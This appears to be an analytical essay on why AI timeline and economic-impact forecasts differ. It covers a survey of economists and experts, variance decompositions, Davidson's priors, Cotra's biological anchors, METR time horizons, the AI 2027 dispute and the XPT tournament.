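A survey conducted between October 2025 and February 2026 covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It took eight hours on average, compared with about 15 minutes for AI Impacts' survey. Respondents forecast American GDP growth, the labour force participation rate (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) and other outcomes for 2030 and 2050. They gave an overall forecast, then separate forecasts for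 slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and said how likely each scenario was. The scenarios closely resemble LEAP's and describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it.

The average economist gave rapid progress a 14% chance. The median economist forecast annual growth of 2.5% overall for both 2030 and 2050. Assuming rapid progress, the median forecast was 3.3% for 2030 and 3.5% for 2050.

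Respondents also gave 10th and 90th percentiles for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, and Karger and colleagues fitted curves to them. Respondents didn't give these percentiles for slow and moderate progress, so the researchers merged those two scenarios and derived the merged distribution from the other answers. Suppose an economist expects growth of 2.5% overall and 4.5% with rapid progress, which she considers 20% likely. Rapid progress contributes 0.9 points to her overall figure. The remaining 1.6 points must come from the other 80% of cases, so she implicitly expects 2.0% growth without rapid progress.

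Applying the same step to variances sometimes gives an impossible answer. If her standard deviation is 1 point overall but 2.5 points with rapid progress, rapid progress alone contributes 1.25 to a total variance of 1. Karger and colleagues removed such cases, which made up 11–21% of economists' distributions, depending on the question.

They then applied the law of total variance repeatedly. Let *Y* be the outcome, *I* a randomly chosen forecaster, and *R* whether progress is rapid. The variance of *Y* is the sum of four parts:

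- E[Var(*Y* | *R*, *I*)] is *uncertainty about effects*: how unsure each forecaster would be even if they knew the scenario.
- E[Var(E[*Y* | *R*, *I*] | *R*)] is *disagreement about effects*: how far apart forecasters' mean outcomes lie within the same scenario.
- E[Var(E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*)] is *uncertainty about progress*: how unsure each forecaster is about which scenario will happen.
- Var(E[E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*]) is *disagreement about progress*: how far apart forecasters' probabilities for the scenarios lie.

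Uncertainty and disagreement about progress also depend on how much rapid progress would change the outcome. Let *D* be the difference between the group's mean outcome with rapid progress and without it, and let *p* be each forecaster's probability of rapid progress. Uncertainty about progress equals *D*² times the average of *p*(1 − *p*), and disagreement about progress equals *D*² times the variance of *p*.

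The paper's appendix illustrates this with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without it. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% with it and 2.4% without it. Here *D* is about 5.4 points and the variance of *p* is 0.0225, so disagreement about progress accounts for about 0.65 of the total variance of 6.05, or 11%. Disagreement about effects accounts for only 3%. The method can therefore identify progress as the larger source of disagreement when it is.

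The economists' real answers gave the opposite result.

| Outcome and year | Uncertainty about effects | Disagreement about effects | Uncertainty about progress | Disagreement about progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
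| Median household income, 2030 | 92.8% | 7.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Median household income, 2050 | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 81.0% | 15.3% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 73.7% | 25.3% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Wealth held by richest 10%, 2030 | 80.1% | 13.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| Wealth held by richest 10%, 2050 | 79.0% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Disagreement about effects is much larger than disagreement about progress in every row. But together they make up only 7–16% of the variance for 2030, far less than the half in LEAP. This is probably because the questions are about GDP growth and employment, which recessions and demographic change would make hard to forecast even without AI. Economists know this, so each one's own forecast is uncertain.

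Unlike in LEAP's drug question, disagreement accounts for a larger share of the variance at the longer horizon for all five outcomes, reaching 19–40% by 2050. For labour force participation, the variance due to uncertainty roughly doubles between 2030 and 2050, while the variance due to disagreement grows almost tenfold. Among the AI experts, disagreement about effects alone makes up 62% of the variance in participation forecasts for 2050.

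### Cunningham's contrary reading

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy. They quote the economist Tom Cunningham, who concluded the reverse in 2025: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

Published forecasts give his view some support. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates of how much AI could add to annual growth. Twelve are below 3 percentage points, and the other two are 18 and 30. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate is the lowest, at 0.07 points. He counts 20% of American work tasks as exposed to AI and assumes that firms can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, so AI affects only 4.6% of all tasks. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get 18% growth from a scenario in which machines can do every task within 20 years. The models differ in other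 ways too, but the difference between 4.6% of tasks and all of them must explain much of the gap.

Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, adds that most academic forecasts effectively assume AI will not improve. That applies to Acemoglu's estimate and to one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel.

Yet those two estimates also count against Cunningham. Aghion and Bunel put their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula and got a median of 0.68 percentage points, about ten times his result. Neither estimate allows for better AI, so the difference must come from how much firms use existing AI and how much it saves them. Cunningham also reports that forecasters on Metaculus expect fast AI progress but fairly flat economic variables. He suggests their smooth forecasts could hide a chance of dramatic effects. The forecasts could also mean that many people expect powerful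 AI to change the economy slowly.

The highest numbers in his list are also poor evidence of what anyone believes. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Acemoglu's total of 0.71% over ten years with Korinek's 18% a year, but the 18% is what growth would be if AI automated everything, and doesn't measure how likely that is. The 30% comes from an Epoch AI model. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, said he didn't personally expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

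### Samples, scenarios and dates

The survey includes few people who expect explosive growth. Even the AI experts' median forecast for growth in 2050, assuming rapid AI progress, was 5.3%. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may miss the most extreme beliefs about AI. They also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the distributions, although some experts forecast more.

However, the same pattern appears among the AI experts who did take part. Disagreement about effects accounts for 31% of the variance in their forecasts of growth in 2050, while disagreement about progress accounts for 0.4%. LEAP's economists, who answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, provide similar evidence. Their median probability for rapid progress was 20%, twice that of the economists in the main survey, but both groups' median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5%.

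A more important difference is the size of *D*. For growth in 2030, the published shares imply that *D* is about one percentage point. Disagreement about progress rises with the square of *D*. If *D* were about seven points and disagreement about effects stayed the same (though it might not), the two kinds of disagreement would be equal without anyone changing their probability of rapid progress. The economists did disagree about AI, and the middle half of them gave rapid progress anywhere from a 7% to a 20% chance. The figure in the table is only 0.3% because they expected rapid progress to make so little difference to growth that their disagreement hardly affected the forecasts.

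This partly reconciles the two conclusions. For people who think very capable AI would bring 18% growth, the probability of getting such AI matters enormously, as Cunningham argues, but most of the surveyed economists don't expect that much growth from it. They were told to imagine AI that surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them today, and their median growth forecast for 2050 was only 3.5%. Unless they pictured something much weaker than the description, their forecasts differ from those of the explosive-growth models because of their views about economics.

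The economists may have pictured different things, though. The rapid-progress scenario has no upper limit, so one economist could imagine AI that barely meets the description while another imagines AI far beyond it. The method would count the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about AI's effects. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it is small, because the respondents' written explanations suggest they read the scenarios similarly.

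A similar problem exists at the lower end, where someone who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes has no other option to choose. That scenario includes robots that can unload dishwashers in some homes by 2030, while *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* cites a Metaculus forecast of mid-2032 for a household robot that would roughly fit that description.

Merging slow and moderate progress also hides some disagreement about how fast AI will progress. The middle half of economists gave slow progress a 17% to 60% chance, a much wider range than for rapid progress. But the median growth forecasts for 2030 are close, at 2.0% under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress. If the probability of slow progress has a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, separating the two scenarios would reclassify only about 1% of the total variance as disagreement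 about progress. Disagreement about progress would then be several times larger, but still far smaller than disagreement about effects.

A more serious problem is that the dates don't match. The 2030 growth question covers average growth from 2025 to 2029, but the scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030. Even if progress is rapid, the most powerful systems might arrive after that growth period, so *D* was always likely to be small.

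The scenarios stop at 2030, so they leave out twenty years of AI progress that could affect the 2050 forecasts. Two economists could agree that progress will be moderate until 2030, while one expects full automation by 2040 and the other never expects it. They disagree about an AI timeline, but the method counts any resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about AI's effects. This could explain some of the growth in disagreement from the 2030 forecasts to the 2050 forecasts.

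The survey therefore shows fairly convincingly that disagreement about whether progress will be rapid by 2030 explains little of the spread in these economists' forecasts. It can't show the same for disagreement about AI progress over the following two decades. A better test would describe AI's capabilities in, say, 2040 and ask about growth over the following decade.

### The same gap can have different causes

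A large disagreement share shows that experts' means differ, but not why. The early and late experts, with means of 2032 and 2052, might use different forecasting models. They might instead use the same model, but the early expert works at an AI company and includes results from systems that nobody outside the company has seen. Or both might privately expect 2042, but publish dates that suit their employers or readers. The variance of their means is 100 in all three cases. If some experts' answers would change from one day to the next, the formula also counts that noise as disagreement.

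Real disagreements can also cancel out. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 50% chance and expects it would add 2 percentage points to growth, while another gives it a 10% chance and expects it would add 10 points. Both expect AI to add 1 point overall. Comparing only the means of their overall forecasts would show no disagreement, although they disagree about both AI and economics.

Finding out why forecasts differ requires changing one thing at a time. If the early and late experts' forecasts move closer after they see the same evidence, differences in information probably explain part of their 20-year gap. If the gap shrinks when they put their own inputs into one shared model, part of it came from using different models.

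## How the choice of forecasting model changes the date

Ajeya Cotra, who built a model to forecast transformative AI, put her median date at 2050. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar kept Cotra's formula but replaced several of its inputs with superforecasters' forecasts, and got a median of about 2090. People who use the same model can therefore differ by about 40 years if they choose different inputs.

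Using a different model can change the forecast just as much. Epoch AI compared five models, whose estimates of the chance of transformative or general AI by 2050 ranged from 8% to 47%. Three were outside-view models, which rely on how long comparable projects or changes have taken and ignore most details of AI, and their estimates were all 11% or lower. The 47% came from Cotra's inside-view model, which projects how much computation AI developers will be able to buy.

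### Counting years without success

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) built an outside-view model for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The model estimates how likely AGI is by a given year from the perspective of someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort researchers were putting in and that nobody had built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

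He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Before the first trial, every chance between 0% and 100% counts as equally likely, so the average is 50%. After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). By 2020 researchers had failed for 64 years, so the chance for the following year was 1 in 66, and the chance over the 16 years to 2036 was 20%.

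Davidson rejects this answer because the rule, applied in 1956, gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting in months instead of years would raise the second figure to 99%, although nothing about AI would have changed.

His solution is to replace the 50% with a *first-trial probability*, which he chooses by judgment. Write it as 1/*N*. If failures count as heavily as they do in Laplace's rule, the chance of success in the next year, after *n* failures, is 1/(*N* + *n*). The chance of going *k* more years without AGI is then a product in which almost everything cancels, leaving

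P(no AGI within *k* years) = (*N* + *n* − 1) / (*N* + *n* + *k* − 1)

and so

P(AGI within *k* years) = *k* / (*N* + *n* + *k* − 1)

Davidson's central choice for the first-trial probability is 1/300. After 70 years of failure since 1956, the formula becomes *k*/(369 + *k*). This gives about a 6% chance of AGI by 2050 (*k* = 24). The chance rises to 17% by 2100 and reaches 50% in 2395.

New evidence hardly changes these numbers. The chance of success in the next year was 1 in 300 in 1956 and is 1 in 370 now. Everything that has happened in AI since 2020 counts as six more failures, which lowered the yearly chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. People who accept this version of the model therefore have little to disagree about except *N*. If *N* is 100, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 12%, and if *N* is 1,000, it is 2%.

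Davidson considers that whole range reasonable but admits his arguments for it are weak. One argument uses 11 ambitious advances that scientists and engineers set out to make, which took a median of 75 years. That median alone would imply an *N* of 76. He settles on a higher number after considering other comparisons, such as how rarely a technology transforms work and society.

Davidson also tries defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the computation that developers use for the largest AI systems, instead of as a year. A decade of fast growth in computation then contains many more trials than a decade of slow growth. This raises his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 15%. Counting researchers' working years instead gives 8%. After combining the three versions and allowing for the chance that AGI is impossible, he estimates 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that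 he finds plausible give estimates from 1% to 18% for 2036.

### Buying enough computation

Cotra's 2020 report, known as *biological anchors*, also treats computation as the main input, but it tries to estimate how much would be enough. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. In her model, developers can afford to train transformative AI in the first year when

spending × FLOP per dollar ≥ FLOP needed with 2020 methods ÷ improvement in algorithms since 2020

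The left-hand side is the amount of computation a developer could buy for one training run. The right-hand side falls over time because better algorithms need less computation to achieve the same result.

Nobody knows how much computation transformative AI needs, so Cotra based her estimates on six biological comparisons, which she called anchors. The lowest starts from the computation a human brain does over a lifetime and has a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP. The highest starts from all the computation that nervous systems did over the course of evolution and has a median of about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Of the four in between, one is based on the information in the human genome, and three are based on neural networks comparable to the brain and differ in the length of the task the network has to learn from. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into a wide probability distribution for the computation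 required, so the model produces a curve of probabilities over time.

A simplified version with a single requirement shows which inputs matter. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ FLOP. If transformative AI needs 10³⁵ FLOP, which is near the middle of the anchors, the gap is a factor of 10¹². If *effective compute* (computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) grows by a factor of *g* each year, closing the gap takes 12/log₁₀(*g*) years.

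According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate the gap would close in 22 years, around 2042. Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 put the growth at 10.7-fold a year, which would close the gap around 2032.

Most of that ten-year difference comes from algorithms. Cotra's assumptions amount to an efficiency gain of about 30% a year, while Epoch's figure is 200%. Correcting only her assumptions about algorithms would have moved the simplified date to 2033. She based her estimate mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She slowed this to a halving every two to three and a half years because researchers can't optimise directly for transformative AI as they can for a narrow benchmark.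 The adjustment was sensible, but progress at the frontier turned out to be faster than in the study. Later research found that algorithms improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

The anchors attracted more criticism than the growth rates did, but they matter less. In the simplified version, making the requirement ten times larger delays the date by 1.8 years at Cotra's growth rate and by one year at Epoch's. Astral Codex Ten claims that dropping every anchor except the most plausible one would barely change the result, while Hadshar describes the model as very sensitive to the computation requirement. These claims seem to conflict, but both can be right. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so removing them leaves the middle estimate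 of the requirement where it was. Changing that middle estimate by a factor of 100,000 would shift the date by nine years at Cotra's growth rate.

Another weakness is that Cotra entered the growth rates as single numbers. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research objected that this made the model overconfident. Using a distribution for the rate of algorithmic progress would have accounted for the chance of much faster progress than expected, which would have raised the probability of early dates. Instead, the model gave less than a 10% probability to dates as early as the ones that now look typical.

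In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 without changing the basic structure of the model. According to Epoch AI, she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative and become more confident that scaling up existing methods would reach it. Part of the ten-year shift therefore came from changing what she was forecasting. She now works at METR, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) she calls METR's time horizons the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive.

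### Extending the length of tasks

METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs AI systems on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates an AI system's success rate to how long the task takes a person. METR reads the time horizon off this curve, usually at a success rate of 50%. The simplest forecast assumes that the horizon keeps doubling at a constant pace:

years to target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

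Suppose the current horizon is 16 hours and the target is a working year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon must grow 125-fold, which takes about seven doublings. Someone who thinks AI needs a horizon of three working years has to add another 1.6 doublings.

| Doubling time | Years to a one-year horizon | Years to a three-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 4 months | 2.3 | 2.9 |
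| 7 months | 4.1 | 5.0 |

In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for progress since 2024. Its estimate for 2019 to 2025 is roughly seven months, and several later estimates by other organisations are close to four months. With these doubling times, counting from May 2026, a working-year horizon would arrive between early 2028 and the middle of 2030. The date therefore depends more on how much of the past a forecaster includes in the trend than on whether the target is one working year or three.

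METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. All seven doublings in the calculation lie beyond that limit, so nobody can check the early ones until METR builds longer tasks. The date also depends on the success rate used. The Mythos preview's 80% horizon is about three hours, which is 9.3 doublings short of a working year. At four months per doubling, reaching a working year would take 3.1 years instead of 2.3.

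It is also unclear what a time horizon of one working year would mean for AI research or the economy. METR's tasks are well specified and have checkable results, while researchers spend much of their time deciding what is worth doing. Horizons for other kinds of work, such as graphic design or forecasting, could be very different. Using the trend to predict a date for AGI therefore requires a further argument that AI can do other work as well as it does these tasks.

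The AI Futures Project uses time horizons in a model that looks more like Cotra's. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group's original model used time horizons to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. Cotra's report uses the brain for this purpose, but time horizons have the advantage that METR can measure them in AI systems. Using them also makes the forecast depend on METR's latest data. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group lists METR's revised measurements among its reasons for moving to earlier dates.

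### Growth that is faster than exponential

The table assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Many forecasters expect them to get shorter, which makes growth *superexponential*. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. Seven doublings then take

4 × (1 − 0.9⁷) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 21 months

instead of 28. If the pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, after which no task would be too long for AI. But the first three doublings would take 10.8 months, compared with 12 under ordinary exponential growth. A difference of five weeks would be easy to miss in noisy measurements, so data that fit both curves about equally well can support very different dates.

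There are two separate arguments for acceleration. AI may speed up the research that improves it, and increasing the length of tasks AI can handle may get easier as the tasks get longer. Going from one-day to ten-day tasks may require new abilities, such as recovering from mistakes, but a system that can handle a 100-year project probably has every skill it would need for a 1,000-year one.

The second argument was at the centre of a dispute about *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025 along with a model of when superhuman coders would arrive. The blogger titotal criticised the model for having very little empirical validation. Titotal argued that nothing in the data supported superexponential growth, and that the authors' choice of curve was arbitrary. The authors had also used their own judgment of when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, a test of AI research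 engineering, instead of the date from their fitted curve. A graph they had posted on social media didn't show a typical run of the model.

Eli Lifland, replying for himself and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. He agreed that the graph was misleading, dropped one of his arguments for superexponential growth, and accepted that the RE-Bench forecast didn't fit well with the time-horizon data. On the main issue, he still thought that a forecast of AGI has to include important factors that nobody has measured, and that leaving them out would be worse than estimating them. He admitted that his curve was fairly arbitrary but found titotal's alternative less plausible. He also pointed out that the reference solutions for RE-Bench already score 1.0, while a fitted curve titotal had discussed levels off at 0.5.

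Lifland originally gave a 45% chance that growth would be superexponential even without help from AI research. His updated versions of the model gave a probability of about 25–40% for superhuman coders by the end of 2027. He estimated that someone confident that growth wouldn't be superexponential should give a much lower probability, though still above 10% if they accepted the rest of the model. The shape of the curve could therefore account for more than half of the probability, and the data available in 2025 couldn't show which shape was right. titotal was right that the evidence didn't favour the superexponential curve over others. But a constant doubling time is also an assumption about the future, and its simplicity doesn't make it safe to extend over seven more doublings.

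The same model can also give different dates when people estimate its inputs differently. The published forecast included results from three sets of estimates. The set from forecasters at the company FutureSearch gave a median of 2032, while the others gave 2027 or 2028.

### Automation that pays for more automation

Economic models also cover what happens after AI becomes capable. In Epoch AI's GATE, the model behind the figure of 30% annual growth mentioned earlier, investment buys computation and research, which allow AI to do a larger share of tasks. This raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more computation. The user chooses inputs such as how much effective compute would automate every task, and the model projects automation and growth over time. The date of transformative AI is the year growth crosses the user's chosen threshold.

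The date depends heavily on whether tasks can replace one another. In a simplified economy, all tasks are needed in fixed proportions, and machines do the automated ones at almost no cost. When AI can do a share *s* of the tasks, all the workers move to the rest, and output rises to 1/(1 − *s*) times its original level. If AI takes over the first half of the tasks in ten years, output doubles, which is growth of about 7% a year. If its share rises from 50% to 90% in the next ten years, output rises fivefold, or more than 17% a year. A forecaster who defines transformative AI as growth above 15% a year would therefore date it to the second decade, although AI could already do half the tasks by the end of the first.

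Growth would probably be slower than this in practice, because firms have to build the machines and reorganise around them. It might speed up earlier if people could easily substitute the goods that AI makes cheaply for the ones it doesn't. Economists have long argued about how easily one good can replace another, and someone can hold firm views on that without having any view about algorithms.

Output can also feed back into investment within the AI industry. In 2023 Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model in which AI speeds up AI research. Astral Codex Ten reports that this change moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Two years later, John Crox put Epoch's measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030.

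This sequence roughly separates the effect of the model's structure from the effect of its data. Adding the feedback loop brought the date forward by 10 years, and replacing guesses with measurements brought it forward by another 13. The two changes interact, because with faster growth AI can help with research sooner. The split would therefore have been different if Crox had corrected the growth rates before Davidson added the loop.

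### Keeping the model and changing the inputs

Hadshar kept the structure of Cotra's model but changed some of its inputs. The new inputs came from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and experts on existential risk answered forecasting questions similar to some of those in Cotra's model. Hadshar kept Cotra's estimate of how much computation transformative AI would need, because the tournament hadn't asked about it.

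| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Years for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of computation for the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Years for that spending to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for better algorithms to halve the requirement | 2–3.5 | 1.6 |

The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms but much more pessimistic about spending, which was the largest single reason their inputs gave later dates. Cotra thought a company might spend $100 billion on computation for one training run by 2040. To reach that level from $1 billion, spending must double 6.6 times, which would take 17 years at her rate and 56 years at theirs. From the superforecasters' starting point of $35 million, it would take 96 years at their rate.

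Cotra's model gives a 20% chance that the necessary computation will be affordable by 2050 when run with the superforecasters' median inputs, compared with 46% for her own inputs. By 2100 the figures are 60% and 78%. Within the superforecasters' range, the inputs most favourable to early AI give a median date of about 2065, and the least favourable give one after 2100. The experts' inputs give similar results, except that their most favourable set gives 51% by 2050, slightly above Cotra's 46%.

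Hadshar's companion post, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, puts the median from the superforecasters' inputs at about 2080. The later date better fits the published probabilities of 35% for 2070 and 60% for 2100, since a straight line between those points crosses 50% in 2088.

The companion post also reports two earlier dates, 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. These are the participants' direct answers about when an "advanced AI" would exist, not outputs of Cotra's model. To qualify, a system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. A system could do all of that without transforming the economy.

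Hadshar's comparison is imperfect because the tournament's questions didn't quite match Cotra's inputs. The superforecasters predicted retail prices for chips, and Cotra estimated that large companies pay two to three times less. The question about algorithms concerned image classification, where Cotra expected faster progress than on AI in general. Hadshar tried slowing the superforecasters' estimate of algorithmic progress to allow for this, and the results barely changed.

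Hadshar then repeated the exercise with Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a 2023 model that resembles Cotra's but replaces the biological anchors with scaling laws. Scaling laws are measured relationships between the computation developers use to train an AI system and how well it performs.

| Median date for transformative AI | Model's original inputs | Experts' inputs | Superforecasters' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
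| Cotra's model | about 2050 | similar to superforecasters' | about 2090 |
| Direct Approach | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |

Replacing the original inputs with the superforecasters' moves the date by about 40 years in Cotra's model and by 29 years in the Direct Approach. Switching between the two models while keeping the superforecasters' inputs moves it by about 25 years. On this evidence, inputs matter somewhat more than the choice of model, at least for these two models, which work in similar ways.

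Even the 25-year gap overstates how much the models differ in structure, because some of it comes from an input that only Cotra's model received. Hadshar couldn't use the superforecasters' hardware price forecasts in Epoch's Direct Approach, because the question didn't correspond to any of its inputs. The superforecasters expected prices to fall slowly, which was one of the two main reasons for the late date in Cotra's model but had no effect in Epoch's.

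The inputs differ partly because the forecasters used different data. Epoch drew on research published after the tournament closed, and some superforecasters started from outdated prices. They expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch estimated that a run had already cost about $60 million by 2023. Cotra's forecast for FLOP per dollar was also wrong by then, though closer than theirs. Her forecast of a $1 billion training run in 2025 still looked far too high.

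Forecasters used different rules to predict how quickly spending would grow, so better data wouldn't have removed their disagreement. At Epoch's range of 34% to 91% a year, spending doubles every one to two and a half years, while at the superforecasters' range of 6% to 11%, it doubles every seven to eleven years. Many superforecasters took the current cost of a training run and applied a modest multiplier. Cotra worked backwards from how much a large company could borrow and from what governments had spent on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Forecasters who seem to disagree about the value of one parameter in Cotra's model can therefore be disagreeing about which smaller model to use for that parameter.

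### Choosing how much to trust each model

Most forecasters know of several models and give each some weight. Epoch AI asked its staff how likely each of its five models was to be essentially right. One employee gave 83% of the weight to Cotra's model and 8% to Davidson's outside-view model. Another gave them 42% and 50%. Averaging the five models' results for 2050 gives a 41% chance of transformative or general AI with the first employee's weights and 26% with the second's. The model results are the same in both averages, so the difference comes entirely from the weights.

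The choice of target can have an even larger effect. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance that transformative AI will be affordable to train by 2070. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance and transformative AI only 3.75%. The survey defined transformative AI as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. As in the simplified economy, growth that fast could come long after AI had learned to do most jobs.

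But the target can't explain the whole gap between 35% and 3.75%. Hadshar thinks the superforecasters would probably have rejected Cotra's assumptions, so some of the gap is a disagreement about structure. Some of it may also be noise. Only about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, yet 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI would arise by the end of 2072. The median superforecaster also gave growth above 15% a *lower* chance by 2100 than by 2070, which is inconsistent.

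### Whether the date or the model comes first

Correcting a model should move a forecaster's date by a predictable amount if the date came from the model. If the forecaster instead chose inputs to match a date they already had in mind, the model mostly shows what they would have to believe to justify that date.

Some forecasters say openly that they reason from inputs to forecast and also from forecast back to inputs. Davidson writes that he sometimes used his sense of a reasonable probability to narrow down the inputs, and adjusted both until they were consistent. This is easy to do in his model because the first-trial probability matters most and almost no data bear on it directly. Growth rates leave less room for such adjustment because Epoch and others can measure them.

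Kokotajlo recalls changing each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought was right, which gave him a median of around 2030. A critic replied that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, forecasters must be choosing parameters to fit an intuition they already have. Kokotajlo answered that he thought playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure. He accepts that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, and he defends the practice as a way of making intuitions precise.

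The critic's conclusion doesn't quite follow. Cotra's model gives about 2030 when someone enters fast enough growth, and Crox got the same date from its successor using measured rates. We can't tell from the date alone whether Kokotajlo chose his parameters because they gave the answer he wanted or because he had a better idea than Cotra of how fast algorithms were improving.

The dispute with titotal offers slightly better evidence, because Lifland described how his own views had changed. He said the model first moved him to earlier dates, and its latest revision then moved him somewhat later. He also said Kokotajlo had moved his own forecast from an earlier date to 2028, largely because of the model. Lifland agreed that the model's many free parameters were a reason to distrust its results, and that he had probably tuned some of them towards his existing beliefs unintentionally. Still,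 a forecaster who only wanted support for a story set in 2027 would have had little reason to let the model move his forecast past that year.

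## Whether experts converge when they share evidence and argue

If experts gave different dates only because they had different information, sharing it should bring the dates closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice put people who disagreed about AI through months of structured argument, and hardly anyone changed their view. But both exercises were mostly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and people can disagree about that while expecting AGI in the same year.

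### The 2022 tournament

The superforecasters' inputs that Hadshar put into Cotra's model came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months in 2022. They first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then mixed the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team could also read another team's reasoning.

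The organisers wanted to reward accuracy, but nobody can check a forecast for 2100 until then. Instead, they offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and predicted other participants' forecasts well, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to produce a consensus together.

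At the end, the median superforecaster gave human extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, while the median expert in a relevant field gave it 6%. The groups were furthest apart on AI. Few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise conclude that neither group substantially changed the other's views.

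The tournament also asked about timelines, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Hadshar reports the final median forecasts.

| Chance that Bostrom affirms AGI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |

The groups differ a lot about 2050 and much less about 2100. On the separate "advanced AI" question, the superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a typical 90% range of 2035 to 2120, and the experts' median was 2046, with a typical 90% range of 2029 to 2097. The 14-year gap between the medians is small next to these ranges, which span 85 and 68 years. Even if discussion had closed that gap, most of each forecaster's own uncertainty would have remained.

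Final forecasts show how much of a gap was left, but not whether discussion had narrowed it. They also come from few people. Only 12 to 15 experts answered the Bostrom question. In the tournament, five AI experts gave a median probability of 25% that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, but in a survey afterwards, 23 AI experts gave 5%. The superforecasters said about 3% both times. The gap between the two groups shrank from 22 percentage points to 2, most likely because more experts answered, though the survey also came later and didn't pay for accuracy.

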